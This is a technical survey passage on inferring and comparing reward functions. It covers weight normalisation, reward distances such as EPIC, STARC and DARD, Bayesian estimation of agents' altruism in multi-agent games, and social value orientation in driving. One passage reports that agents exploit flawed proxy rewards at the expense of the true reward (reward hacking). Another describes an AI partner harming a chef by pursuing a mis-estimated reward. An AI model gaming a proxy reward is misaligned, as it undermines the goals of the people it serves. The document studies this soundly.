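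Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' solution is to weight the possible options by how probable they seemed before any evidence came in. Gustafsson, following the economist Marcus Pivato, regards these weights as ad hoc. The choice of weights matters because duplicate options change the variance. The rewards 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.82. Adding two more copies of the middle option reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, which increases every normalised difference by 29%. An observer who scales rewards by their spread over a set of states and actions faces the same problem, and must decide which states and actions to include and how much weight to give each.

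*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator on the project, is less confident than the published article. It concedes that the search for a principled normalisation failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that any normalisation that yields efficient outcomes without making one party a dictator is sensitive to irrelevant options and can reward lying. In the film example, Ben could turn his 1.5-to-1 defeat under the first rule into a tie by claiming to dislike the eight films in the middle.

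The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the general methods suffer from "apparently fatal flaws" and would compare theories only where they share principles that provide a common measure. The equivalent for two agents would be a feature that we have independent reason to think matters equally to both, and we cannot get that reason from their behaviour alone.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open what a normalisation means. It could be a claim about how strong people's preferences really are, a fairness rule that limits the influence of someone with extreme preferences even when those preferences really are stronger, or a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. An observer who adds several agents' normalised rewards to choose a joint policy needs one of these interpretations, because the scale then determines how much influence each agent has.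 No interpretation is needed for a table of unit-length reward weights that only describes each agent's trade-offs.

### What to report

A published comparison of reward weights should state the scheme and the units of every feature, since the reversal example shows that either can change the result. It should also give the assumed temperature or learning rate and any convention that fixes the offset or shaping. If the scheme uses a spread or range, the comparison should specify the situations or policies over which that is calculated. For learners, it should also include the stage of training.

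Dividing the ends of a weight's confidence interval by the estimated length of the weight vector ignores the uncertainty in that length. A better method is to draw many plausible weight vectors, either from a Bayesian posterior or by refitting to resampled data, normalise each one, and report how much the results vary. The same samples show how often one agent's normalised weight is higher than the other's.

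One can check whether a ranking of two agents, A and B, depends on the scheme by dividing the absolute value of each agent's weights by the absolute value of its weight on the feature of interest. If B's ratio is at least as large as A's for every other feature, then A's normalised weight on the feature of interest is at least as large as B's, whether the weights are scaled to unit length, to absolute values that sum to one, or to a largest absolute value of one. Changing a feature's units multiplies both agents' ratios for that feature by the same number, so the conclusion holds in any units.

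The agents in the reversal example fail this check. Relative to the first feature's weight, the other three weights have sizes of 1, 0 and 0 for A and about 0.39 each for B. The choice of units can therefore make either agent's first weight the larger, whether the weights are scaled to unit length or so that their absolute values sum to one. An observer should not report that one agent cares more about the first feature, but can still compare their trade-offs. One unit of the first feature is worth one unit of the second to A and about 2.6 units to B, and rescaling either agent's weights doesn't change that.

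## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If two reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, an observer can compare them by putting their weights on a common scale. But rewards estimated by a neural network, or separately for each state and action, have no shared weights to rescale. Two such estimates may also differ by potential shaping. For example, the rewards that the method of Jacq and colleagues recovers from different training steps differ in this way.

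In the two-state example, γ is 0.5 and the only reward is 1 for staying in B. An observer estimates the reward from the learner's first soft policy improvement but assumes a temperature of 2 instead of 1. The estimated rewards are −1.64 for staying in A, −0.96 for moving from A, −0.32 for staying in B and −3.00 for moving from B. This estimate is correct up to shaping and scale, but rescaling it to unit length gives (−0.46, −0.27, −0.09, −0.84), which is still far from the true reward of (0, 0, 1, 0).

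### Three steps to a distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both shaping and scale and does not require training a policy. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a related family of distances, whose name stands for "standardised reward comparison". The recipe has three steps:

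1. Replace each reward by a standard representative, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping.
2. Divide the representative by its size, as measured by a norm, to remove the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the first step, STARC can use any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. If V(s) is that policy's expected return from state s under the reward r, the representative is

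c(r)(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s')],

where the expectation is over the next state s'. Shaping adds g(s) − γE[g(s')] to the reward and g(s) to V(s), so its effects cancel. Averaging over s' also removes differences that no policy can respond to, such as those between the two rewards on the slippery grid.

The next table applies this step to the true reward, the observer's estimate, and a changed reward that also gives 0.6 for staying in A. The fixed policy chooses at random.

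| State and action | True | Estimate | Changed | c(true) | c(estimate) | c(changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −1.64 | 0.6 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A, move | 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, stay | 1 | −0.32 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| B, move | 0 | −3.00 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.25 | −0.55 |

The estimate's representative is twice the true one. Dividing each by its length (1.80 for the estimate, 0.90 for the true one) gives the same vector, (−0.14, 0.14, 0.69, −0.69), so the distance is zero.

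Under the changed reward, staying in A forever is worth 1.2 and moving to B is worth 1, so staying is better. After the second step, the changed reward's representative is (0.29, −0.29, 0.64, −0.64). The straight-line distance from the true reward is 0.61. Skalse and Abate halve such distances so that they run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.31.

The distance changes gradually, without a jump when the best action changes. If the reward for staying in A were 0.4, moving would still be best, but the distance would already be 0.20, because some of the inferior policies rank differently under the two reward functions. The best-response error that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use would be zero in that case.

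### EPIC and impossible transitions

EPIC ("equivalent-policy invariant comparison") finds its representative without using the transition probabilities. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are independent draws from fixed distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The representative is

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

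The last two steps use the correlation ρ between the two representatives over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. In the table's example, EPIC gives the same distances as STARC, 0 and 0.31, when the distributions over states and actions are uniform and the coverage distribution covers the four possible transitions.

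However, m(s) averages over next states that the agent may be unable to reach. In the two-state environment, an agent that stays in A never arrives in B, but EPIC still needs a reward for that transition. The next table shows how much this reward can matter.

| Rewards compared | EPIC | STARC | Order of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, and the same with 10 for the impossible transition | 0.73 | 0 | Identical |
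| True reward and its negative, both with 1,000 for the impossible transition | 0.003 | 1 | Opposite |

In the first comparison, EPIC treats two rewards as unrelated even though they always lead to the same behaviour. In the second, the two rewards disagree completely about everything the agent can do, but the shared 1,000 hides this.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, explain why this is a practical problem for learned rewards. A neural network has never seen a household robot teleport across a room, so the reward it gives for doing so is arbitrary. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions. Its representative is

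r(s, a, s') + E[γr(s', U, Y) − r(s, U, X) − γr(X, U, Y)],

where U is a random action, X is a state the model predicts after s, and Y is a state it predicts after s'. DARD then measures correlation in the same way as EPIC. The last term can still pair two states that no action connects, but they are at least close to the transition under comparison.

Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. In their example, two gridworld rewards have the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slips. If it can slip, one reward favours a longer route away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but an observer who trained policies only in the grid without slipping might conclude that they were equivalent.

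### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret, here the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If π₁ and π₂ are optimal for the rewards r₁ and r₂, and J₁ is the expected return under r₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖r₁‖ D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r₁‖ the size of the reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the optimal policies. It must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under either policy, at any time step, as in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any transition probabilities for which the coverage is adequate.

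The possible loss approaches zero as D does, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of the loss. For the true and changed rewards in the two-state example, the bound exceeds 19, although an agent starting in A can lose at most 1.

STARC bounds the loss as a fraction of what is at stake in the environment. Suppose r₂ ranks a policy π₂ at least as high as another policy π₁. For every such pair, whether or not the policies are optimal,

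J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U (max J₁ − min J₁) d(r₁, r₂),

where d is the STARC distance, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any two rewards, some such pair of policies has a loss of at least

L (max J₁ − min J₁) d(r₁, r₂),

where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

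These constants can matter a lot in practice. In the two-state example, the best action in A changes when the reward for staying there reaches 0.5. Just above that point, the STARC distance is only 0.26. But an agent that starts in A and optimises the changed reward stays there and loses everything it could have earned under the true reward. U must therefore be at least 3.9, and an observer who sees a distance of 0.26 cannot assume that only about a quarter of the return is at risk.

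Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's bound because it compares the loss with the size of the reward, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same. They also proved that EPIC has no upper bound of STARC's kind, and that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when both order all policies identically. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. DARD's transformation is also not a form of shaping, so it is unclear whether the transformed reward always ranks policies as the original does.

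No distance that ignores the transition probabilities can have a lower bound in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the states, all policies earn the same under any one reward function, however different the reward functions are. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for one environment at a time, so an observer who wants to use a reward function in another environment has to recalculate the distance with the new transition probabilities.

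### How well the distances predict performance

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared learned rewards with the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return |
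|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, small distances corresponded to good policies, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The distance also closely tracked regret while the reward models were still training, so it can help assess intermediate estimates.

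Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside the reward. In the original maze, these policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the learned rewards failed. So a policy that imitates the observed agent well is weak evidence that the reward learned with it is right.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own method, EPIC. It equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Neither the random policy nor the expert goes there often enough for EPIC to detect the difference, but the mixture of the two does.

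Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a simulated robot arm, using one reward learned from preferences and another learned from labels. The policy trained on the preference reward scored 33, and the one trained on the label reward scored 82. EPIC still placed the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165 versus 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 versus 0.050), but the small difference gave little indication of how much worse the preference-trained policy would be. DARD also works poorly where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison.

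In a broader test, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norm. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of measures mattered more for EPIC's representative, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination based on the largest difference.

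STARC was less accurate when Skalse and colleagues estimated it from samples on a robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 2, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been zero but came out at 0.90. The distances were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the four rewards correctly, but an observer comparing estimates from two stages of training could easily mistake an error as large as the first one for a real change in the reward.

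A small distance also does not guarantee that a reward is easy to learn from. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after seeing the resulting behaviour. On ten manipulation tasks, the average EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The rank correlation between distance and performance was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on locomotion tasks. One possible reason is that EPIC ignores shaping by design, but shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from in a limited number of steps.

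### Missing transitions

All these distances need rewards for enough transitions. An observer that has the whole reward function can evaluate any transition, but if it has only a table of rewards for recorded transitions, EPIC's averages may be badly wrong. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with a constant reward with random shaping added. EPIC removed the shaping completely when every transition was present, but when 77% of the transitions were missing, the representative of a single reward had a standard deviation of 7.36 between trials, when it should have been the same every time.

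Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages over transitions that are more likely to be in the data. They tested it by using IRL to infer rewards from recorded behaviour, then using each reward's nearest neighbours to identify which agent it came from. For maximum-entropy IRL in the game StarCraft II, accuracy was 74.8% with SRRD, 74.1% with EPIC, 73.9% with DARD and 72.3% with a plain correlation. SRRD significantly outperformed EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of environment and reward type, but its advantage was usually small for inferred rewards, which may differ in ways other than shaping.

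Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test STARC, because calculating V(s) can take a lot of computation in large environments. However, STARC only requires evaluating a fixed policy, not finding the best one.

| Distance | Knowledge of the transitions | Proven bounds on regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | None | Upper, relative to the size of the reward |
| DARD | A model, which can be learned | None |
| STARC | Enough access to sample them | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |
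| SRRD | Recorded transitions | Upper |

As with the spread of features, an observer who tracks a reward estimate through training should measure distance on the same transitions at every stage, including some that the learner no longer makes.

### Why correlation is weaker evidence

A plain correlation does not remove shaping, so it can be higher for the wrong reward. In the two-state example, the changed reward has a correlation of 0.82 with the true one, while the observer's estimate has a correlation of only 0.67, even though it leads to the right policy.

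Correlating the returns of whole episodes removes the effect of shaping only if shaping adds the same amount to every episode. Gleave and colleagues show that if episodes start in different states, shaping can make the returns of two unrelated rewards correlate almost perfectly, because both returns then depend mainly on the starting state.

A high correlation is also measured only on the behaviour that produced the data. An agent that optimises an estimated reward looks for situations where the estimate is unusually high, including ones where it is wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a positive correlation between the true reward and a flawed substitute in three of four environments, but agents still exploited the substitute at the expense of the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026)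 therefore train agents to do well under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the available one.

Another alternative is to compare rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which checks whether a reward ranks trajectories as a person does. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for pairs of trajectories as

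(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X and Y count the pairs that are tied in only one of the rankings. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with true ones because training policies would be too expensive, and because it tests the ranking of all the sampled trajectories instead of only the best.

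Shaping can distort this coefficient too, unless all the trajectories start in the same state and are long enough for any shaping left at the end to be negligible. In the two-state example, shaping with g(A) = 6 reverses the true order by ranking a trajectory that starts in A and moves to B above one that stays in B throughout.

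## Weights that agents place on one another's rewards

Sometimes an observer wants to know why an agent values an outcome as well as how much. A chef who passes ingredients to a colleague may enjoy passing them, or may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two motives. In their model, each agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and the agent's own action, and an altruism level λᵢ. When it acts in a group, the agent pursues the effective reward

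Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average intrinsic reward of the other agents).

The model builds on an altruism scale that Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own. An agent with a negative λ will give up some of its own reward to harm the others. If every agent has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. If every agent in a group of n has λ = n − 1, they all have the same effective reward and the game is fully cooperative.

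### Why one group is not enough

Suppose chef 1 can pass a tomato to a partner or keep it. A partner who receives the tomato either cooks it or ignores it, and then the shift ends. Let p be the extra intrinsic reward that chef 1 gets from passing, and q the reward that the partner can expect after receiving the tomato. If both chefs follow Boltzmann policies, then

τ ln(π(pass)/π(keep)) = p + γλ₁q.

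Let τ = 1, γ = 0.9, p = 0.2 and λ₁ = 0.5. Chef 2 gets a reward of 2 for cooking and 0 for ignoring the tomato, so it cooks 88% of the time and q is 1.76. Chef 1 then passes the tomato 73% of the time. An observer who knows q can conclude only that

p + 1.59λ₁ = 0.99.

The true values satisfy this equation, but so do λ₁ = 0 with p = 0.99 and λ₁ = 1 with p = −0.59. Chef 1 could therefore be selfish and like passing tomatoes, or altruistic and dislike it.

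The same ambiguity affects any pair of agents. Let m₁(s) and m₂(s) be the agents' average intrinsic rewards in state s under the observed policies. Averaged over the partner's actions, the effective rewards are r₁(s, a) + λ₁m₂(s) and r₂(s, a) + λ₂m₁(s). Now choose any other altruism levels λ₁′ and λ₂′ whose product is not 1. The equations

m₁′ + λ₁′m₂′ = m₁ + λ₁m₂

m₂′ + λ₂′m₁′ = m₂ + λ₂m₁

then have a solution in every state. Adding m₁′ − m₁ to the first agent's intrinsic reward and m₂′ − m₂ to the second's gives exactly the same effective rewards as before, and therefore the same behaviour. Unless the observer has some other restriction on the rewards, one pair's behaviour fits almost any combination of altruism levels.

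Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even if the altruism levels were known, the intrinsic rewards could be recovered from behaviour in one group only up to potential shaping.

### What a second group adds

Suppose chef 1 also works a shift with chef 3, who gets no reward from cooking. Now q is 0, and chef 1 passes the tomato 55% of the time, so p = 0.2. The first equation then gives λ₁ = 0.5. Changing the partner changes q, the term that λ₁ multiplies, but not p, chef 1's own taste for passing.

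The example is easy because the observer knows that an ignored tomato is worth nothing to the partner. If chef 2 also liked just having a tomato, an altruistic chef 1 would pass more often, but the observer could not detect that preference from chef 2's choice between cooking and ignoring. In general, the observer therefore also has to identify the partners' rewards, which means seeing each partner in more than one group.

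The main theorem of Villin and Dimitrakakis covers agents in a logistic equilibrium who share a known temperature. If the observer sees every agent in two sufficiently different groups, it can identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Two groups are sufficiently different if they pass the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, with each set of partners treated as a separate environment. They pass if adding a constant is the only change to the agent's reward that amounts to shaping in both groups. The partners must therefore behave differently in the two groups, in a way that changes the consequences of the agent's actions.

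This need not require many groups. If there is one more agent than the game has places, three groups are enough for every agent to appear at least twice. For example, three chefs in a two-player game can form three pairs, with each chef in two of them.

The theorem needs an exception for the case where all of an agent's partners are indifferent between all outcomes. The agent's altruism level then multiplies a constant and has no effect on behaviour, so it cannot be inferred from any number of groups. The proof is also incomplete. Villin and Dimitrakakis separately rule out three ways to hide a change in λᵢ: adjusting the agent's values, its own intrinsic reward, or the other agents' intrinsic rewards. This does not by itself exclude a combination of all three.

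### How altruism depends on the scale of rewards

An altruism level compares one agent's reward with another's, so it depends on the units of both. With two agents, the effective rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁r₂

R₂ = r₂ + λ₂r₁.

Suppose we multiply agent 2's intrinsic reward by a positive number c, divide λ₁ by c, and multiply λ₂ by c. Agent 1's effective reward is then r₁ + (λ₁/c)(c r₂), which is the same as before. Agent 2's becomes c r₂ + cλ₂r₁, which is c times what it was. If we also multiply agent 2's temperature by c, both agents behave exactly as before.

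| | Agent 2's intrinsic reward | λ₁ | λ₂ | τ₁ | τ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | r₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled, c = 4 | 4r₂ | 0.125 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the first row the agents are equally altruistic, and in the second agent 2 is 16 times as altruistic as agent 1. No one can distinguish the two descriptions by observing the pair. The altruism levels have the same signs and the same product, 0.25, in both rows.

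Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that all agents have the same temperature, which rules out the second row and makes the two altruism levels comparable. The observer does not need to know this temperature to compare them, because multiplying it and every intrinsic reward by the same number leaves all the altruism levels unchanged.

But if the temperatures differ, the assumption distorts the estimates. Suppose agent 2's temperature is 4 and the observer assumes both temperatures are 1. The observer will infer an intrinsic reward for agent 2 that is a quarter of its true size, a λ₁ that is four times too high, and a λ₂ that is four times too low. Agent 1 will look more altruistic than it is because agent 2 acts more randomly than the observer assumes.

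With three agents, the model has a second way to fix the scale, because it gives each agent a single altruism level for all its partners. Dividing λ₁ by 4 would also reduce agent 1's concern for agent 3, so agent 3's reward would have to be rescaled too. If the observer sees all three pairs and no altruism level is zero, the only rescaling that still works multiplies every reward and temperature by the same number. However, saying that agent 1 cares equally about agents 2 and 3 assumes a common unit for their rewards, and so assumes an answer to the problem of interpersonal comparison. If agents may care more about some partners than others, only the shared temperature is left to supply that unit, and relying on it makes the same kind of assumption.

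### Two Bayesian estimators

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two methods for estimating agents' altruism levels and intrinsic rewards from recordings of several groups. Both methods place priors on the rewards, altruism levels and temperature, then sample from the posterior.

The direct reward posterior (DRP) extends ordinary Bayesian IRL. For each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels, it computes a logistic equilibrium for every group and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under it. Computing so many equilibria is slow. The method also assumes that each candidate has only one equilibrium, which is not guaranteed at low temperatures, as the hunting game showed.

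The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) infers rewards without computing equilibria. It first samples policies that fit each group's recorded actions, without considering rewards. It then scores each candidate set of reward functions by how close these policies are to an equilibrium under it, using a factor exp(−c × gap), where c sets how strictly the observer expects the agents to be near equilibrium. In the more successful version, the KL divergence between each agent's policy and its soft policy improvement is summed over all states, and the gap is the largest total for any agent. At a logistic equilibrium, every policy equals its own soft improvement, so the gap is zero. A second version measures the gap by how much an agent could gain by switching to its best response.

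### Results in random games

In the main test, four agents played randomly generated games in groups of three, which allowed four different groups. Each game had 512 states and five actions, and the observer had a total of 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. The table gives the mean squared error in the altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
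| PORP, soft-improvement gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two older methods, MAMQL (Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning) and MA-AIRL, to the altruism model but not to several groups, and gave both the true temperature. The fairest comparison is therefore with the other one-group results, where the first version of PORP still did better, though by much less than in the headline figures.

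The true altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. If random guessing means a uniform draw from that range, the best score corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6. An observer who always answered 0 would score 0.5, better than both older methods.

DRP's result with one group is surprising, since altruism should not be identifiable from one group. The result is probably due to all the intrinsic rewards lying between 0 and 1 and the estimators being given this range, which excludes many of the other rewards that would fit the behaviour. DRP was less reliable in games with four players, where its performance declined as the observer got more data. It also took about 16 times as long as PORP in the main test, according to the timings in Villin and Dimitrakakis's appendix.

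In the appendix, both estimators also did badly when the prior over rewards was very narrow or very wide, and with a nearly uniform prior the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. With about 200 trajectories, the estimates evidently still depend heavily on the prior.

### A kind partner that does harm

A second experiment used a small version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. Chef 1 got a reward for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The observer had 1,000 trajectories, either from one pair or divided among all three pairs.

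Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef in the first pair with an AI partner. The AI pursued the estimated intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced, plus λ_AI times the estimated intrinsic reward of the remaining chef. They varied λ_AI from −8 to 8 and compared the remaining chef's true return with the return that chef would have received if the AI had known the true rewards.

| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the chef's return |
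|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

When it saw only one pair of chefs, PORP was hardly better than MAMQL at estimating altruism, so nearly all of its advantage came from seeing the chefs with different partners. Even the best altruism estimate may be less precise than its error of 0.008 suggests. If the random guesses again came from the range −5 to 5, that error means a typical mistake of about 0.26, as large as the whole range of true values. The low errors in the other two columns are better evidence that the method works, because they measure what the AI partner needs.

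The partner built on PORP's three-pair estimates helped the other chef more as λ_AI rose. With MAMQL's estimates, raising λ_AI did not help the other chef and sometimes made things worse.

Suppose chef 1 blocks the cooking pot only to annoy chef 2. An observer may mistake this spite for a preference and conclude that chef 1 likes standing at the pot. An AI partner that wants to be kind to chef 1 would then leave the pot free instead of cooking, and chef 1 would have less soup to deliver. Increasing λ_AI, the weight the AI places on chef 1's reward, does not correct the mistake. If the estimate of that reward is r₁ + e, where e is the error, the AI's objective contains λ_AI r₁ + λ_AI e, so a larger λ_AI scales up the error along with the true reward. An AI with a high λ_AI pursues r₁ + e almost exclusively, and chef 1 loses whenever r₁ and e conflict and e dominates.

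### Social value orientation in driving

Researchers on self-driving cars estimate a closely related quantity from real traffic. Psychologists describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others by an angle φ, called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, give a driver the utility

cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward).

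Dividing by cos φ gives λ = tan φ, as long as the driver gives its own reward a positive weight. A selfish driver has an angle of 0°, one who weights both rewards equally has 45°, and a competitive one has −45°. The angle depends on the units of the rewards, just as λ does. Doubling the scale of the other driver's reward would change an angle of 45° to about 27° for the same behaviour.

Schwarting and colleagues used IRL to learn the reward functions from recordings of a US motorway. To estimate a driver's angle, they predicted the driver's path for many candidate angles and gave more weight to those whose predictions came closer to the actual path. Over 92 merges, their method reduced the error in predicted positions by 25% compared with a model that treated other cars as moving obstacles. The reduction was about 20% compared with the same game between selfish drivers, so part of the gain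 came from modelling the interaction as a game.

The estimated angle changed within a single merge. In one example, a driver looked selfish at first, more prosocial while dropping back to let another car in, and then selfish again. A person's regard for others is unlikely to change so much in a few seconds, so the shift may instead reflect something the model leaves out, such as the driver noticing the other car late. In a simulation with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the cars strongly affected each other and drifted away afterwards, because an agent's concern for others can be inferred from its actions only when those actions affect them.

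Splitting a driver's rewards into "own" and "other" is also difficult, because avoiding a collision benefits both drivers. In *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023) therefore weigh individual rewards, such as progress, against a group reward for keeping the cars apart. They scale both rewards by their spread before combining them, so the angle that represents the weighting depends on the data used to measure that spread. They also assume that all drivers have the same two rewards and differ only in this angle.

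Zhao and colleagues applied this to 613 encounters between left-turning and oncoming cars at a Shanghai junction. Left-turning drivers who yielded had an average angle of about 11°. Those who went first fell into a cooperative group, averaging 15°, and a competitive group, averaging −19°. The competitive drivers tended to have more time to spare, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07). If so, the angle partly describes the situation rather than the person, since a driver may cut in more boldly when it is safe. When Zhao and colleagues re-estimated one encounter with two other utility functions, the angles followed the same trend but had different values.

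Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate the angle with Bayesian IRL and update it in real time to predict how nearby cars will move. Their likelihood in effect sets the temperature to 1 for every driver. The angle is the only free parameter, so any difference in how consistently people drive can only show up as a difference in angle. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, object that a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, from a selfish one, who cares a great deal about their own. They therefore use a separate parameter for how much safety and comfort matter overall. They also point out that drivers can rarely tell where others want to go, so their simulated drivers care about each other's safety and comfort but not about each other's destinations.

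### Altruism in agents that are still learning

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, because otherwise their behaviour would change as they learned about each other. The behaviour of agents that are still training usually does change in this way. Suppose chef 1 has not yet noticed that chef 2 cooks the tomatoes it receives and that chef 3 doesn't care about them. Chef 1 passes tomatoes to both equally often, and the observer infers λ₁ = 0 when the true value is 0.5. As chef 1 learns about its partners, the estimate rises, and chef 1 seems to become more altruistic.

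A partner's learning can have the opposite effect. Suppose agent 2 in the rescaling example behaves at first as if its temperature were 4 and later as if it were 1, while the observer assumes 1 throughout. The estimate of λ₁ starts four times too high and falls to its true value as agent 2 improves. Agent 1 appears to lose most of its concern for agent 2, although agent 1's reward has not changed.

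PORP allows for an imperfect equilibrium, but it penalizes a candidate reward for any distance from one. While an agent is still learning, its policy differs from its soft improvement, so even the true reward has a positive gap. A reward under which the current policy is already optimal has a gap of zero, so PORP will rank it above the true reward unless the priors outweigh the difference. One possible remedy is to compare the soft improvement with the learner's next policy instead of its current one, as the inversion theorem of Jacq and colleagues does. The partners' changing policies might then provide some of the variation that would otherwise require new groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave learning agents to future work.
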